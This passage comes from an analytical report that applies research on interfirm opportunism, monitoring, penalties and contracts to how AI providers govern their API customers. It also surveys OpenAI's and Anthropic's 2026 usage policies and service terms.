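| Uncertainty | −0.012 | about 0% | 50% |

Shared norms clearly have the strongest link to lower opportunism, and Hawkins and colleagues report that all earlier studies found this link. It is still modest, since four in ten relationships with stronger than usual norms also have more opportunism than usual. A provider therefore could not safely stop checking a partner just because the two firms get on well.

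The figure for formal controls averages conflicting results. Of the eight studies that examined them, four found more opportunism where controls were heavier and four found less. Hawkins and colleagues also counted contracts, written procedures and centralisation (one firm keeping the decisions to itself) as formal controls. Centralisation was consistently associated with more opportunism, while the results for contracts and procedures were mixed. An AI provider that writes its usage policy alone and changes it at will is closer to centralisation than to a negotiated contract.

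The small average correlation for dependence also understates its effects. Specific investments discourage opportunism by the firm that makes them and encourage it by its partner, so surveys of the two firms should find correlations with opposite signs, and averaging them cancels much of the effect. The average correlation is 0.21 if the signs are ignored. Hawkins and colleagues could not separate the two cases because it was sometimes unclear which firm had invested.

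A later meta-analysis, *Effectiveness of Contracts in Marketing Exchange Relationships* (2020), distinguishes how detailed a contract is from how much a firm uses it to settle disputes or make its partner perform. Opportunism tended to be lower when contracts were more detailed but higher when firms used them more. Greater detail and greater use were both associated with better economic performance and stronger norms, which is evidence against the idea that written terms generally damage a relationship.

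Firms invoke a contract most when a partner is already cheating them, so the correlation between invoking contracts and opportunism doesn't show that a firm should write a thorough contract and then rarely use it, as Macaulay's businessmen did. A provider that cited its usage policy mainly to customers it had caught breaking it would produce the same correlation, even if every warning did some good.

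The content of the clauses matters as well. *Revisiting the Relationship between Contract Governance and Contractors' Opportunistic Behavior* surveyed 262 owners of Chinese construction projects about the contractors they hired. It separates strong-form opportunism, which breaks the written terms, from weak-form opportunism, which breaks only unwritten expectations. More elaborate binding obligations were associated with less of the strong form. Clauses on coordination were associated with less of the weak form, but clauses on monitoring were associated with more of it. Perhaps contractors that expect inspection do little beyond what the inspector will check, or perhaps owners write monitoring clauses for contractors they already doubt.

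*Revisiting the interplay between contractual and relational governance* (Cao and Lumineau, 2015) is the largest pooled study of contracts and norms together, covering 33,051 relationships from 149 studies. Relationships with more contractual control also had more trust and stronger norms, which shows that firms use these controls together. Contracts, trust and norms jointly reduced opportunism, and each contributed to the reduction. This is encouraging for a provider that wants both contracts and norms, but it does not establish that strong norms make a contract work better.

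In newer work on trust, *Calculative trust, relational trust, and organizational performance* combines 60 studies and separates trust based on a partner's incentives (calculative) from trust based on the relationship itself (relational). Both kinds improved performance, by different routes. Calculative trust is close to the compliance condition, since one firm relies on another because it can see what the other would lose. However, the outcome is again performance, and a profitable partnership may still involve cheating. *A meta-analytic review of the effects of organizational control* (Crosno and Brown, 2014) pooled studies of monitoring and other direct controls and found generally positive effects.

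### Why the correlations may mislead

Most surveys rely on one manager's account of another firm. That manager can report only the cheating that was discovered, and successful cheating usually isn't. If firms with good relationships check their partners less, they will discover and report less cheating, and norms will appear to prevent opportunism when they only conceal it. Managers' fear of being cheated also affects their answers. Hawkins and colleagues found that dependence had a stronger link with opportunism in studies that measured the threat of it than in studies that measured actual conduct.

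Some of the link between norms and opportunism may also come from the wording of the questions. A manager who agrees that both firms share any helpful information can hardly then say that the partner withholds it. Opportunism could also damage the norms, since a manager whose partner has just broken a promise will probably give low marks for solidarity, whatever the relationship was like the month before.

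Most researchers have data from only one point in time. Surveys that follow the same firms over time could show which came first, but Roehrich and colleagues found few such studies, even though the relationships in question often last for years.

Selection is another problem, because firms choose their partners and prefer honest ones. Suppose that norms had no effect on opportunism, that each standard deviation of extra honesty lowered opportunism by 0.6 standard deviations, and that honesty and norms had a correlation of 0.5. A survey that did not measure honesty would then find a correlation of about −0.3 between norms and opportunism (−0.6 × 0.5), almost exactly the pooled figure. These numbers are invented but not extreme, so selection alone could account for the best-supported finding in the field.

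If selection is the explanation, a provider that wants less misuse should focus on choosing partners well, because building a warm relationship with a dishonest partner would not help.

For contracts, selection could work in the opposite direction, since firms may write longer contracts for deals that worry them. Suppose that an extra standard deviation of contract detail lowers opportunism by 0.2, an extra standard deviation of risk raises it by 0.6, and the correlation between contract detail and risk is h. The estimated effect of contract detail in a survey that omits risk would then be −0.2 + 0.6h. If h is 0.5, the estimate is +0.1, so more detailed contracts would appear to increase opportunism even though they reduce it.

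Cao, Li and colleagues (2018) estimate h in *A meta-analysis of the exchange hazards–interfirm governance relationship*, which combines 167 articles covering 38,183 relationships in 35 countries. They tested whether firms use more contracts and more relational controls when they face hazards, meaning investments specific to the relationship, a changeable environment and difficulty in judging the partner's performance. The average correlation with hazards was 0.04 for contracts and 0.12 for relational controls. They did not study opportunism.

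At 0.04, the bias in the example nearly disappears, and a survey would find an effect of about −0.18. This is somewhat reassuring about the average study, but less so about any particular one, because results varied far more between studies than chance would explain. The hazards that Cao and colleagues measured are also features of the deal, and don't include a manager's private suspicion of a particular partner, which may be what leads a firm to call its lawyers.

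National culture accounted for part of the variation. Hazards and contracts were more closely correlated in more individualist countries. An increase of one standard deviation in individualism added about 0.03 to the correlation, which is large compared with the average of 0.04. Hawkins and colleagues found a related difference, with formal controls associated with less opportunism outside the United States. Their evidence was thin, since 23 of the 31 studies used American samples and only one of the rest came from outside the West, but the Chinese results of Liu et al. fit the pattern. An API provider's terms may therefore have different effects in different countries.

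### What carries over to AI providers

The firms in these surveys most resemble a provider's large partners, such as a bank that negotiates its own contract and works with the provider's engineers for a year. It is reasonable to expect a detailed contract to help with such partners. *Contract Specificity and Its Performance Implications* (Mooi and Ghosh, 2021) describes a trade-off in which detail clarifies who is responsible for what and discourages a partner from reopening the deal, while open terms leave room for useful changes later. The age limit for a companionship app, for example, belongs in the contract. But the partners cannot know when they sign what next year's model will be able to do, so they need a shared expectation that they will discuss such changes.

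Similarly, Cannon and colleagues found that when uncertainty was high, better performance was associated with relational norms rather than more detailed contracts. Custom deployments count as highly uncertain because models change every few months and their output is hard to evaluate. Norms of information exchange are probably the most useful to a provider, since it relies on partners to report problems.

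Contracts and norms may have weaker effects on AI developers' customers and partners than they had in the surveys. Hawkins and colleagues found that norms reduced opportunism less in services than in the sale of goods, which they attributed to the difficulty of checking a service. Access to a model is a service, and the conduct that worries a provider happens out of its sight. In the buyer–supplier studies, the buyer also often judges the seller, whereas an AI provider is a seller trying to restrain its buyers. The studies of hotels and foreign distributors are better guides because they involve a company trying to control the businesses that bring its product to the public.

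A more serious difference is that these surveys measure opportunism by asking managers how a partner treats their own firm. A deployer could pay its bills on time, share its plans and keep every promise to the provider, and still let fraudsters use its product. The provider's account manager would rate it high on solidarity and low on opportunism. Even a large pooled correlation therefore doesn't show that partners on good terms with each other protect third parties.

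The surveys also mostly cover pairs of firms. Of the publications Roehrich and colleagues reviewed, 78 per cent dealt with pairs and fewer than 2 per cent with networks. When a deployer buys Claude through Amazon, three firms are involved, and good relations between Amazon and Anthropic may do nothing to restrain the deployer.

Very little of the survey evidence applies to the thousands of customers who sign up with an email address and a payment card. They all accept the same terms, so a survey of one provider's customers could not compare more and less detailed contracts. Questions about norms would also make little sense to them, because a developer who has never had contact with the provider's staff cannot say whether the two "do not mind owing each other favors". The samples also don't include anyone like the reseller who opens a new account after each ban. Managers answer questions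 about firms they know and, for the most part, still do business with, so they are unlikely to describe one that used a false name and vanished after a month.

Even Dogru, who set out to study the digital economy in *Customizing Governance Mechanisms To Reduce Opportunism In Buyer-Supplier Relationships*, surveyed manufacturers. Among 137 of them, Dogru found five combinations of contracts, monitoring, communication and norms that reduced opportunism. An AI provider that negotiates with its large customers may likewise have several workable mixes. With an anonymous account, the provider has no relationship to build on and no special terms to negotiate, so it can only check who the customer is, monitor what the account does and close it.

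## Enforcement records and experiments: when monitoring deters and when it backfires

If a provider can only check an anonymous customer's identity, watch its traffic and close its account, it needs to know whether watching and closing work. Wei, Zhuang and Li (2022) observe in *Impact of Contract Specificity and Enforcement on Channel Opportunism and Conflict* that researchers have concentrated on what contracts specify and paid little attention to how firms enforce them. Some evidence on enforcement comes from manufacturers, franchises and one law firm's files. Other evidence comes from experiments, mostly with students, in which researchers impose controls on some people and not on others to test whether the controls change conduct.

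### Watching results and watching conduct

Monitoring raises a partner's chance of getting caught (p in the compliance condition), but it can also offend the partner. Psychologists call it reactance when people push back because they feel that someone is restricting their freedom. A supplier that resents its customer's inspectors may cut corners wherever they are not looking.

Heide, Wathne and Rokkan (2007), in *Interfirm monitoring, social contracts, and relationship outcomes*, studied buyers and suppliers over time to find out whether monitoring reduces or increases a partner's opportunism. Output monitoring, such as inspecting delivered goods, reduced it, while behaviour monitoring increased it. But when the two firms already had an informal understanding about how they would deal with each other, which Heide and colleagues call a social contract, behaviour monitoring also reduced opportunism,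 and output monitoring reduced it more than it did in other pairs.

The study followed the firms over time, so cheating that came before the monitoring is less likely to be mistaken for an effect of it than in most surveys. Still, a buyer may have tightened its checks because of a suspicion it never reported to the researchers.

*Reassembling the Governance System*, which appears to describe an earlier version of the same research, explains that the prior understanding makes monitoring legitimate in the partner's eyes, so the partner does not react against it. In that version, the success of monitoring in general depended on such an understanding, but in the published results output monitoring worked even without one.

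Based on these findings, an AI provider's automated filters, which monitor output, should cause less trouble than a demand to see how a deployer verifies ages. But a buyer who inspects a delivery is looking at its own goods, whereas a hospital considers a model's answers to its patients to belong to the hospital and the patients. The hospital may well find a scan of those conversations more intrusive than an auditor's visit, which would reduce or eliminate the advantage of output monitoring.

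A provider and a large partner can agree in advance what the filters look for, who reads the flagged samples and how soon the partner hears about a problem. A small customer that ticks a box to accept the terms has at least received notice of the monitoring. It is unknown whether notice has the same effect as an understanding between two firms that have talked to each other, and there is reason to doubt it, since few customers read the terms they accept.

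### Severe penalties and likely ones

Firms punish some breaches more severely than others, and Antia and Frazier (2001) tried to explain why in *The Severity of Contract Enforcement in Interfirm Channel Relationships*. A dealer who has seen the manufacturer forgive other dealers will expect a smaller penalty than the contract specifies.

A firm can also reward good conduct beyond what the contract requires. *Contracts, extracontractual incentives, and ex post behavior in franchise channel relationships* (Kashyap, Antia and Frazier, 2012) examined such incentives alongside contracts in the American car industry. An AI provider could offer early access to a new model or an engineer's help with a difficult product, which would raise v in the compliance condition.

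The most useful field evidence on penalties concerns gray markets in manufactured goods, which marketers usually respond to with harsher punishment. In *How does enforcement deter gray market incidence?*, Antia, Bergen, Dutta and colleagues (2006) tested this approach with a survey of manufacturers and an experiment. They examined the severity, certainty and speed of enforcement. Severity alone had no effect, and enforcement deterred gray marketing only when manufacturers combined several of these features.

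The compliance condition accounts for part of this, since a larger penalty changes little if distributors think the manufacturer will almost never catch them. Late penalties also deter less, because a penalty that arrives t years late counts only δᵗ times as much to the offender today. With δ = 0.9, a two-year delay reduces a penalty of 50 to about 40. For a firm with δ = 0.5, which may not be in business by then, the same delay reduces it to 12.5.

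Speed matters even more against a reseller that opens a new account after each ban, because it keeps earning until the provider acts. Suppose a new account costs the reseller $10 to set up and earns it $4 a month. The reseller loses $6 if the provider closes the account after one month, but if the provider takes six months, the reseller makes $14 and opens another. A contractual fine changes neither result if the reseller will never pay it.

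Under the condition, raising F alone should deter somebody as long as p is above zero. Perhaps the distributors put their chance of getting caught near zero, or perhaps people do not multiply probabilities by penalties as the theory assumes. In *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), a review of research on crime, Nagin similarly concluded that the likelihood of getting caught deters offenders more than the severity of the sentence.

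Ending the relationship is the easiest penalty for a provider to impose, and American franchise law provides a rare test of how much it matters. Some states restricted franchisors' right to terminate a franchise. *Incomplete Contracts and Opportunism in Franchising Arrangements* used the adoption of these laws, with data on fast-food outlets over time, to compare two views of how franchisors use that right. They might use it to police franchisees who benefit from the brand's reputation while neglecting their own restaurants, or to seize outlets that turn out to be profitable. Franchising fell after the laws were adopted, which supports the first view. If seizures had been the main problem, protection should have encouraged franchising, because more people would have risked their savings on a franchise.

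The law changed the rules for good and bad franchisors alike, so selection is less of a worry than in a survey. However, the outcome measured is the number of franchises, not how franchisees behaved. It is evidence that franchisors value the threat of termination enough to deal with fewer independent firms when they lose it. An AI provider that had to justify every account closure to a court might similarly stop selling to customers it knows little about.

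### Inside a law firm's files

Most disputes between firms leave no public record. *An Empirical Investigation of Interorganizational Opportunism and Contracting Mechanisms* (Lumineau and Quélin, 2012) instead uses the files of a mid-sized law firm, where one of the two researchers spent four months. It covers all 102 disputes between a single buyer and a single supplier that the firm handled from 1991 to 2005. Each file had 800 to 5,000 pages and included the original contract and the letters between the two sides. Nearly all the companies were European, and their contracts mostly covered distribution, production supplies or IT. Sixty per cent of the disputes ended in litigation.

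Lumineau and Quélin sorted the complaints into strong-form opportunism, such as a letter saying the other firm had not met its commitments under Article 4, and weak-form opportunism, such as a letter accusing it of betraying the spirit of the agreement. Fifty disputes began with strong-form complaints and 52 with weak-form complaints. Many came to include both as they went on, and strong-form complaints eventually appeared in 83 per cent of the disputes and weak-form complaints in 78 per cent.

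They also counted the clauses in each contract. Control clauses gave a firm the right to audit its partner, let a third party inspect the work, set penalties, allowed termination, or provided a safeguard such as a promise to buy back unsold stock. Coordination clauses assigned tasks, set the contract's length, and set out how the partners would reassign work, revise their aims or settle disputes. Contracts with more clauses of either type were less likely to lead to a dispute that began with a breach of written terms, and were associated with lower legal fees. The typical dispute that began with such a breach cost more than twice as much in legal fees as one over an unwritten understanding.

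In 2003 a small French machinery company hired an Austrian manufacturer to make specialised components. The contract detailed how the two would share information each week but included no right to inspect and no penalty. After a few months the French company came to doubt that the components would ever meet the promised conditions, and it had no agreed way to check. Several meetings failed to resolve the matter. The company then hired lawyers, and the dispute lasted another nine months and cost it €21,180 in fees before the two sides settled.

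The finding on clauses is weaker than it looks because every case in the sample is a dispute. If a smaller share of disputes began with a breach of the written terms, a larger share must have begun with a breach of the unwritten ones. Audit rights may have stopped some cheating, but they may also have pushed it into areas the contract did not cover, a possibility Lumineau and Quélin raise themselves. The survey of Chinese construction projects fits the second reading, since clauses on monitoring went with more weak-form opportunism. The files also show which firms had a right to audit, but the analysis did not measure how often they used it.

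Earlier dealings between the two firms, friendly or hostile, had no clear relation to the type of opportunism or to the fees. But only 33 of the 102 pairs had dealt with each other before, and only 17 of those had a cooperative history, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Firms that get on well also settle most of their disputes without lawyers, and those disputes never appear in a law firm's files. Lumineau and Quélin checked that the contracts were about as elaborate as those in two other samples, of Spanish and German alliances, but this doesn't show whether the relationships were typical too.

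Lumineau and Henderson (2012), in *The influence of relational experience and contractual governance on the negotiation strategy*, found that firms with a cooperative past negotiated more cooperatively when a dispute arose. Coordination clauses strengthened this benefit, while control clauses weakened it. Where the past had been hostile, control clauses made negotiation more cooperative. Contracts and norms can therefore complement each other in one relationship and substitute for each other in another, depending on the contract's clauses and how the two firms have treated each other.

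Malhotra and Lumineau's *Trust and Collaboration in the Aftermath of Conflict* (2011) examined how contract clauses affect business partners after a dispute. Control clauses increased a firm's confidence in its partner's competence but reduced its belief in the partner's goodwill, and on balance made the two less likely to keep working together. Coordination clauses made continued collaboration more likely. An AI provider writing a contract with a trusted fine-tuning partner therefore has some reason to specify who reports what to whom, and by when, as carefully as it specifies penalties. If the two have already quarrelled, penalties may ease the conflict.

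Formal and informal arrangements can also undermine each other. In *Ambiguous Adaptation*, Møller Larsen and Lyngsie (2017) studied a large sample of dealings between clients and international service providers to see which ended before the contract ran out. Longer contracts made early endings less likely, and so did investment in the relationship. But clients that added relational investment to a long contract were more likely to see an early ending. Møller Larsen and Lyngsie argue that each arrangement gives the partners a point of reference when something unexpected happens, and that having two leads them to argue about which one applies.

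An AI provider's usage policy might forbid a use that an account manager has informally told a deployer nobody minds. If the provider's enforcement staff then suspend the account, each side has some support for its position. Ending a relationship early is not necessarily opportunistic, and the provider may be right to do it. But a deployer that has received two different answers will probably regard even a justified suspension as a breach of faith.

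### Experiments on contracts, control and trust

Field studies cannot show how the same two firms would have behaved under a different contract, but laboratory researchers can assign contracts at random. Malhotra and Murnighan did this in *The Effects of Contracts on Interpersonal Trust* (2002), with participants who decided how far to trust a partner over repeated exchanges. Some could use binding contracts, which guaranteed cooperation, and others could use non-binding contracts.

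Binding contracts produced cooperation while they lasted, but trust fell sharply when the experimenters removed them. People who had cooperated under a binding contract attributed their partner's good behaviour to the contract, so they had learned nothing about the partner. Those with non-binding contracts attributed it to the partner's character and went on trusting. On this evidence, a provider that has only dealt with a deployer through strict technical limits should not take a clean record as proof that the deployer would behave well without them.

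Falk and Kosfeld's *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006) reports an experiment on how people react to being controlled. An agent starts with 120 points and a principal with none. The agent chooses how many points to give up, and the principal receives double that number. Before the agent chooses, the principal can leave the choice free or impose a minimum. Purely selfish agents would give nothing if free and exactly the minimum if controlled, so the principal should always do better by imposing a minimum. The table gives the average number of points agents gave up.

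| Minimum the principal could impose | Average when the principal left agents free | Average when the principal imposed the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| 10 | 23.0 | 17.5 |
| 20 | 17.4 | 25.4 |

Minimums of 5 and 10 backfired. They stopped the most selfish agents from giving nothing, but most agents gave less, which outweighed that gain. A minimum of 20 was high enough to make up for the resentment. Most agents who reacted badly described the control as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom to choose.

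This famous result has not held up well. In *Hidden costs of control: four repetitions and an extension* (2012), Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner repeated the two lower minimums with 476 students. They found some agents who gave less under control, but the effect was mostly small, and principals who imposed the minimum earned more than those who did not. The reaction seems to be real, but its size depends on who is playing, so the original numbers are a poor basis for policy.

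The game also involves no monitoring. The principal only sets a floor, so the closer parallel at an AI provider is a technical restriction that makes some uses impossible. Deployers might resent such a restriction, but it would still prevent those uses. Their resentment could do harm elsewhere, for example by making them less likely to report a weakness they have found.

How the control comes about matters. Kessler and Leider, in *Norms and Contracting* (2012), let players reach informal agreements about how to act, and a minimum that both players had agreed to often did not reduce effort. Heide and colleagues found similarly that monitoring between firms did less harm if the partners had an understanding before it began. The two studies have little else in common, which makes their similar results more convincing.

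In *Order with Some Law* (2004), Lazzarini, Miller and Zenger tested whether contracts drive out informal cooperation. In their experiment, a contract could cover only some parts of a deal. Players who had a contract also cooperated more on the parts it could not cover. The contract helped most when the two players were unlikely to meet again. When they expected to deal repeatedly, the prospect of future business already encouraged much of this cooperation.

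This runs against the fear that formal terms always undermine goodwill, and it fits the theoretical argument that a contract matters most early in a relationship. It is also compatible with Malhotra and Murnighan, who measured trust after the contract had been removed. Providers rarely withdraw their contracts, so the result from Lazzarini and colleagues is more relevant to most deployers. Malhotra and Murnighan's result matters when a provider considers relaxing its controls for a partner that has behaved well under them.

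### Fines and half-hearted enforcement

In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini report an experiment in ten private day-care centres in Haifa, where a teacher had to stay behind when parents collected their children late. After watching for four weeks, they had six of the centres introduce a fine of 10 shekels, then less than three dollars, for each child collected ten or more minutes late. Lateness in those centres rose until about twice as many parents came late as before. The centres dropped the fine in the seventeenth week, but parents kept coming late.

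The usual reading is that the fine turned an obligation to the teacher into a service with a price. Gneezy and Rustichini also suggest that, before the fine, parents did not know what would happen if they came late too often. The centre might have asked them to leave. Parents learned from the small fine that they faced nothing worse, and they still knew this after it was removed. At 10 shekels, the fine was also cheaper than an hour with a babysitter.

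An AI provider runs the same risk if its first response to a breach is mild and predictable. A deployer may have been cautious because it did not know whether a violation would lead to losing its account. Once it learns that the standard response is a warning email, it may become less careful. This is an argument against advertising a fixed scale of small penalties, though it is in tension with the case for clear rules. A provider could state its rules precisely and still leave open how harshly it will respond to deliberate violations.

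Later evidence on fines is mixed. Holmås, Kjerstad and colleagues (2010), in *Does monetary punishment crowd out pro-social motivation?*, studied Norwegian municipalities that had to pay when they left patients waiting in hospital for a place in long-term care. Stays were longer when the fines applied. This extends the day-care result to dealings between organisations, which one might expect to respond to fines more than parents do. By contrast, Haselhuhn, Pope and colleagues (2012), in *The Impact of Personal Experience on Behavior*, found from a video-rental company's records that customers who had paid a late fee were more likely to return their next films on time. Large fees had more effect than small ones, but the effect faded quickly.

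The two findings are compatible. The video customers already faced a fee and thought of renting as a purchase, so the fee had little sense of obligation to displace. Most API customers are more like the video shop's customers than the day-care centre's parents. A provider's penalties are therefore less likely to backfire, but the effect of a single penalty may also wear off.

In *More Order with Less Law* (2001), Bohnet, Frey and Huck varied the chance that a breach of contract would bring a penalty. One player had to decide whether to enter a contract without knowing if the other would perform it. People performed when enforcement was strong. They also performed when it was weak, because players then had to pick trustworthy partners, which made trustworthiness profitable. Performance was worst at intermediate levels of enforcement, where players entered contracts with people they did not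 trust and the penalty was too unlikely to keep those people honest.

A provider's enforcement against its many small customers is probably middling. It can't afford to choose them one by one, as it does fine-tuning partners, and it catches only some of their breaches. Raising p a little would leave enforcement in the middling range.

### Experiments with real workers and factories

A few experiments have varied how closely organisations monitor people, with real money at stake. *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (2002), by Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, reports one at a company whose callers asked the public for donations and earned more when they reported more pledges. The company checked some of the pledges. When the researchers varied the monitoring, a significant share of the callers cheated more as it fell, as the compliance condition predicts, but many others did not change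 their behaviour. How callers responded was related to how they thought their employer treated them in general.

The same company therefore employed some people who behaved well only when monitored and others who did so without monitoring. If deployers are as mixed as the callers, a provider that relaxes monitoring because most customers behave well will see misconduct from the rest. Treating customers well may increase the number who behave without monitoring, but a provider cannot know in advance which customers those are.

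None of these studies involves harm to outsiders, the main concern in AI misuse, but a study of industrial pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat does. Plants there had to hire and pay the auditors who measured their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms in India* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. The auditors in this group reported more truthfully, and the plants then reduced their emissions.

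The plants' neighbours, like the people who receive a scammer's messages, had no contract with anyone involved. The auditors were loyal to whoever paid them, as the theory predicts when a company chooses its own inspector. Changing who chose and paid them was enough to make the audits useful. This is the strongest available evidence that monitoring can protect third parties. However, these audits were backed by a government that could close a plant, and most outside assessors of AI companies have no such backing.

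In a later experiment, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo and colleagues had the regulator inspect some plants twice as often, choosing the extra visits at random. Compliance improved only slightly. The extra inspections found fewer extreme polluters than the regulator's own choices did, because the inspectors already had a fair idea of which plants to check. Random checks on API accounts would have the same weakness. Most would fall on honest businesses, while checks prompted by a complaint or a sudden change in traffic are more likely to reach an account with a serious problem.

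### Where the records and the experiments agree

The laboratory results come mostly from students who risked small sums and had no business to lose. A firm's response to an inspection it found insulting would pass through managers and lawyers, some of whom care more about the contract than the insult. The field records involve real money, but firms chose their partners and contracts, and researchers saw only the partners that firms had kept or sued. Because these weaknesses differ, a result found in both kinds of evidence deserves some confidence.

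Both support monitoring that the other side has accepted beforehand. The evidence on what to monitor is thinner. Heide and colleagues favour monitoring results over conduct, and the Gujarat audits, which measured emissions, are consistent with this, but no experiment has compared the two directly. The need for sanctions that reliably follow violations has the broadest support, with evidence from gray markets, day-care centres and the experiments on contract enforcement.

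One change to the compliance condition brings much of this together. Let L be everything a deployer loses if the provider catches it, and let m be the gain it would pass up out of conscience or goodwill even if nobody were watching. The deployer then complies if

g ≤ pL + m

Monitoring raises p and may lower m. It backfires when m falls by more than pL rises. The small app from the earlier example had L = 9 and p = 0.1. If its m is 5, it resists gains of up to 5.9. If the provider raises p to 0.5 but offends the app's makers so much that m falls to 1, the limit drops to 5.5, so monitoring has made things slightly worse. If the provider also adds a penalty of 50 that it actually collects, L becomes 59 and the limit rises to 30.5. Weak control can therefore be worse than none even where strong control works, which is the pattern in Falk and Kosfeld's original table.

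For the large partner, with L = 770, p = 0.5 and m = 50, the limit starts at 435. Raising p to 0.6 lifts it to 462 even if the partner loses all its goodwill and m falls to zero. This calculation overstates the benefit of monitoring because it leaves out the information an offended partner stops sharing. When the provider cannot see a fine-tuning partner's data, that information may be worth more than the extra detection.

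For scammers and serial resellers, m is zero from the start, so monitoring has no goodwill to destroy. Deterring them depends only on how soon the provider notices them and how much a new account costs. The resentment comes from honest customers, who sign up through the same form and whom the provider has to watch in the same way until it can tell the two groups apart.

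## The written terms: what providers require of their customers

A business that opens an API account agrees to several documents at once. A services agreement covers payment, suspension and liability, and binds the customer to a separate usage policy that lists prohibited uses of the models. Customers accept the same documents whatever their business or intentions. The documents define what counts as a breach, what the provider may ask, when it may cut a customer off and who pays if somebody sues.

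OpenAI and Anthropic rewrote their usage policies in November 2026. OpenAI's took effect on the 20th, and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, dates Anthropic's to the 12th. The companies' services agreements are older. According to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, OpenAI's current agreement took effect in January 2026 and replaced earlier terms, including a version from May 2025. Anthropic's was still dated June 2025 when ConductAtlas captured it in October 2026.

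### Prohibited uses

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) and Anthropic's *Usage Policy* both prohibit using the models for fraud, malware, weapons, election interference or the sexual exploitation of children. The two companies differ on lawful but contentious uses. OpenAI bans real-money gambling and political campaigning. Anthropic has no rule against lawful gambling, and Rijo notes that it has dropped its ban on targeting voters with personalised messages, although it still forbids deceptive ones. Anthropic bans erotic chat, while OpenAI bans sexual violence, non-consensual intimate content and anything sexual involving minors, but does not ban sexual content for adults in general.

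A business that one provider turns away can sometimes buy from another without breaking either provider's rules, which weakens the threat of a ban.

Google has a similar list, its Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy. The December 2024 version lets Google make exceptions for educational, scientific or artistic purposes, among others.

Many of the rules depend on facts that don't appear in a request. For example, Anthropic forbids customers to look for weaknesses in a computer system without the owner's permission but allows it with permission. The request may be identical in both cases, and the permission is in a letter that Anthropic hasn't seen.

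OpenAI's longest new passage forbids customers to use its models or their output to train substitutes for those models. This includes using them to write practice tasks, score answers or select data for training. The ban applies even if the customer does this work for somebody else and never trains a model itself. OpenAI's stated reason is that a copy can acquire a model's abilities without its safeguards. Anthropic also forbids training on Claude's output without permission. These rules also protect both companies' commercial interests, which gives the companies more reason to enforce them than rules that protect only other people.

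### Duties toward end users

Anthropic also requires deployers to provide human review in 11 areas, including medicine, credit, housing and employment. A qualified person with the authority to change the model's recommendation must review it before anyone relies on it. The deployer must also tell the person the recommendation is about that AI was involved.

An insurer that uses Claude to assess claims may pay a claim in full automatically, because Anthropic exempts decisions that are wholly favourable to the individual from human review. A qualified employee must review any recommendation to refuse a claim or pay only part of it before the insurer acts on it. OpenAI also requires human review of high-stakes actions in insurance but has no such exemption. Anthropic's rule seems sensible because it concentrates reviewers' time on the people who stand to lose, though an insurer could satisfy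 it by having an employee approve every refusal within seconds.

Anthropic's newest requirements for customers apply when Claude controls equipment that could injure someone. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. Limits on speed, force or dose must come from the equipment itself or from a controller that doesn't depend on the model's output.

OpenAI has reworded its rule on professional advice so that it plainly covers deployers. The October 2025 policy forbade "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" unless a professional was appropriately involved. The current policy forbids building or offering tools that give such advice to others without that involvement. It also forbids suggesting that the AI holds professional credentials.

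Every consumer chatbot built on Claude must disclose that it is an AI, at least at the start of each session or in the product's interface. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, deployers must also warn users to check the model's factual statements. Products for minors must meet extra requirements.

Both providers hold the deployer responsible for everything that happens under its account. If the hotel guest from the earlier example gets the booking chatbot to write fraudulent emails, the hotel is responsible for the breach even though its staff did nothing wrong. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement let it ask a customer to suspend a misbehaving user's account. The hotel's guests have no individual accounts, so OpenAI would have to rely on the hotel's cooperation or restrict the hotel itself.

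### Resale, barred countries and barred owners

OpenAI used to review its customers' products in advance. According to its changelog, it had an early rule against generators of tweets and Instagram posts, and later a formal "App Review". In October 2022 it stopped making developers wait for approval, and in November it stopped requiring them to register their applications and turned to monitoring instead. Since 20 November 2026 it has required advance approval again, but only for anyone who runs a platform that gives others direct access to its models.

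A business doesn't need permission just to use a model in a feature of its product, so Shopify's assistant would not count as such a platform. A website that offers little more than a chat window and a choice of models is harder to classify.

Anthropic likewise prohibits unauthorised resale, including services that pass requests through consumer subscriptions or misrepresent which product is sending them. Customers may not open a new account to get around a ban or give access to anyone Anthropic has banned. These rules make the serial reseller's conduct a clear breach, but they don't make it any harder to open a new account.

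Both companies also restrict where their customers may be. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that companies from barred countries such as China had kept using Anthropic's models through subsidiaries elsewhere. Anthropic therefore now refuses any organisation that a barred country controls through ownership, wherever it operates. This includes organisations more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in barred countries.

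Indirect ownership can be difficult to calculate. If a Chinese company owns 60 per cent of a holding company that owns 80 per cent of a software firm in Singapore, multiplying the stakes gives 48 per cent, just under the threshold. Yet the Chinese company can choose the software firm's managers through the holding company. Anthropic's broader test of control would still exclude the firm, provided that Anthropic learns who owns the holding company.

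OpenAI's May 2025 agreement set no ownership threshold of its own. Customers promised that neither they nor their users were in countries under a US embargo or on official lists of restricted parties, and that they would carry out any know-your-customer checks on their users that export law required. This left the checking of users to customers, who are better placed to do it than OpenAI but lose a paying user whenever they find a problem.

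### Questions, suspension and appeal

The agreements give providers little power to inspect their customers. Anthropic's customers must cooperate with reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify who they are and how they use the service. Anthropic can ask the homework company how it tests its filter, but the clause gives Anthropic no right to visit the company or examine its records. OpenAI's 2025 agreement let customers request independent auditors' reports on OpenAI's security but did not provide for audits of customers.

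Providers have much stronger rights to cut customers off. Anthropic may suspend a customer immediately if it reasonably believes that the customer, or any of the customer's users, is breaking its rules. It promises reasonable efforts to give notice and to restore service once the problem is fixed, but it is not liable for losses the suspension causes. To end the contract over a breach, it must give the customer 30 days' notice and a chance to fix the breach. It can also end the contract on 30 days' notice without giving a reason.

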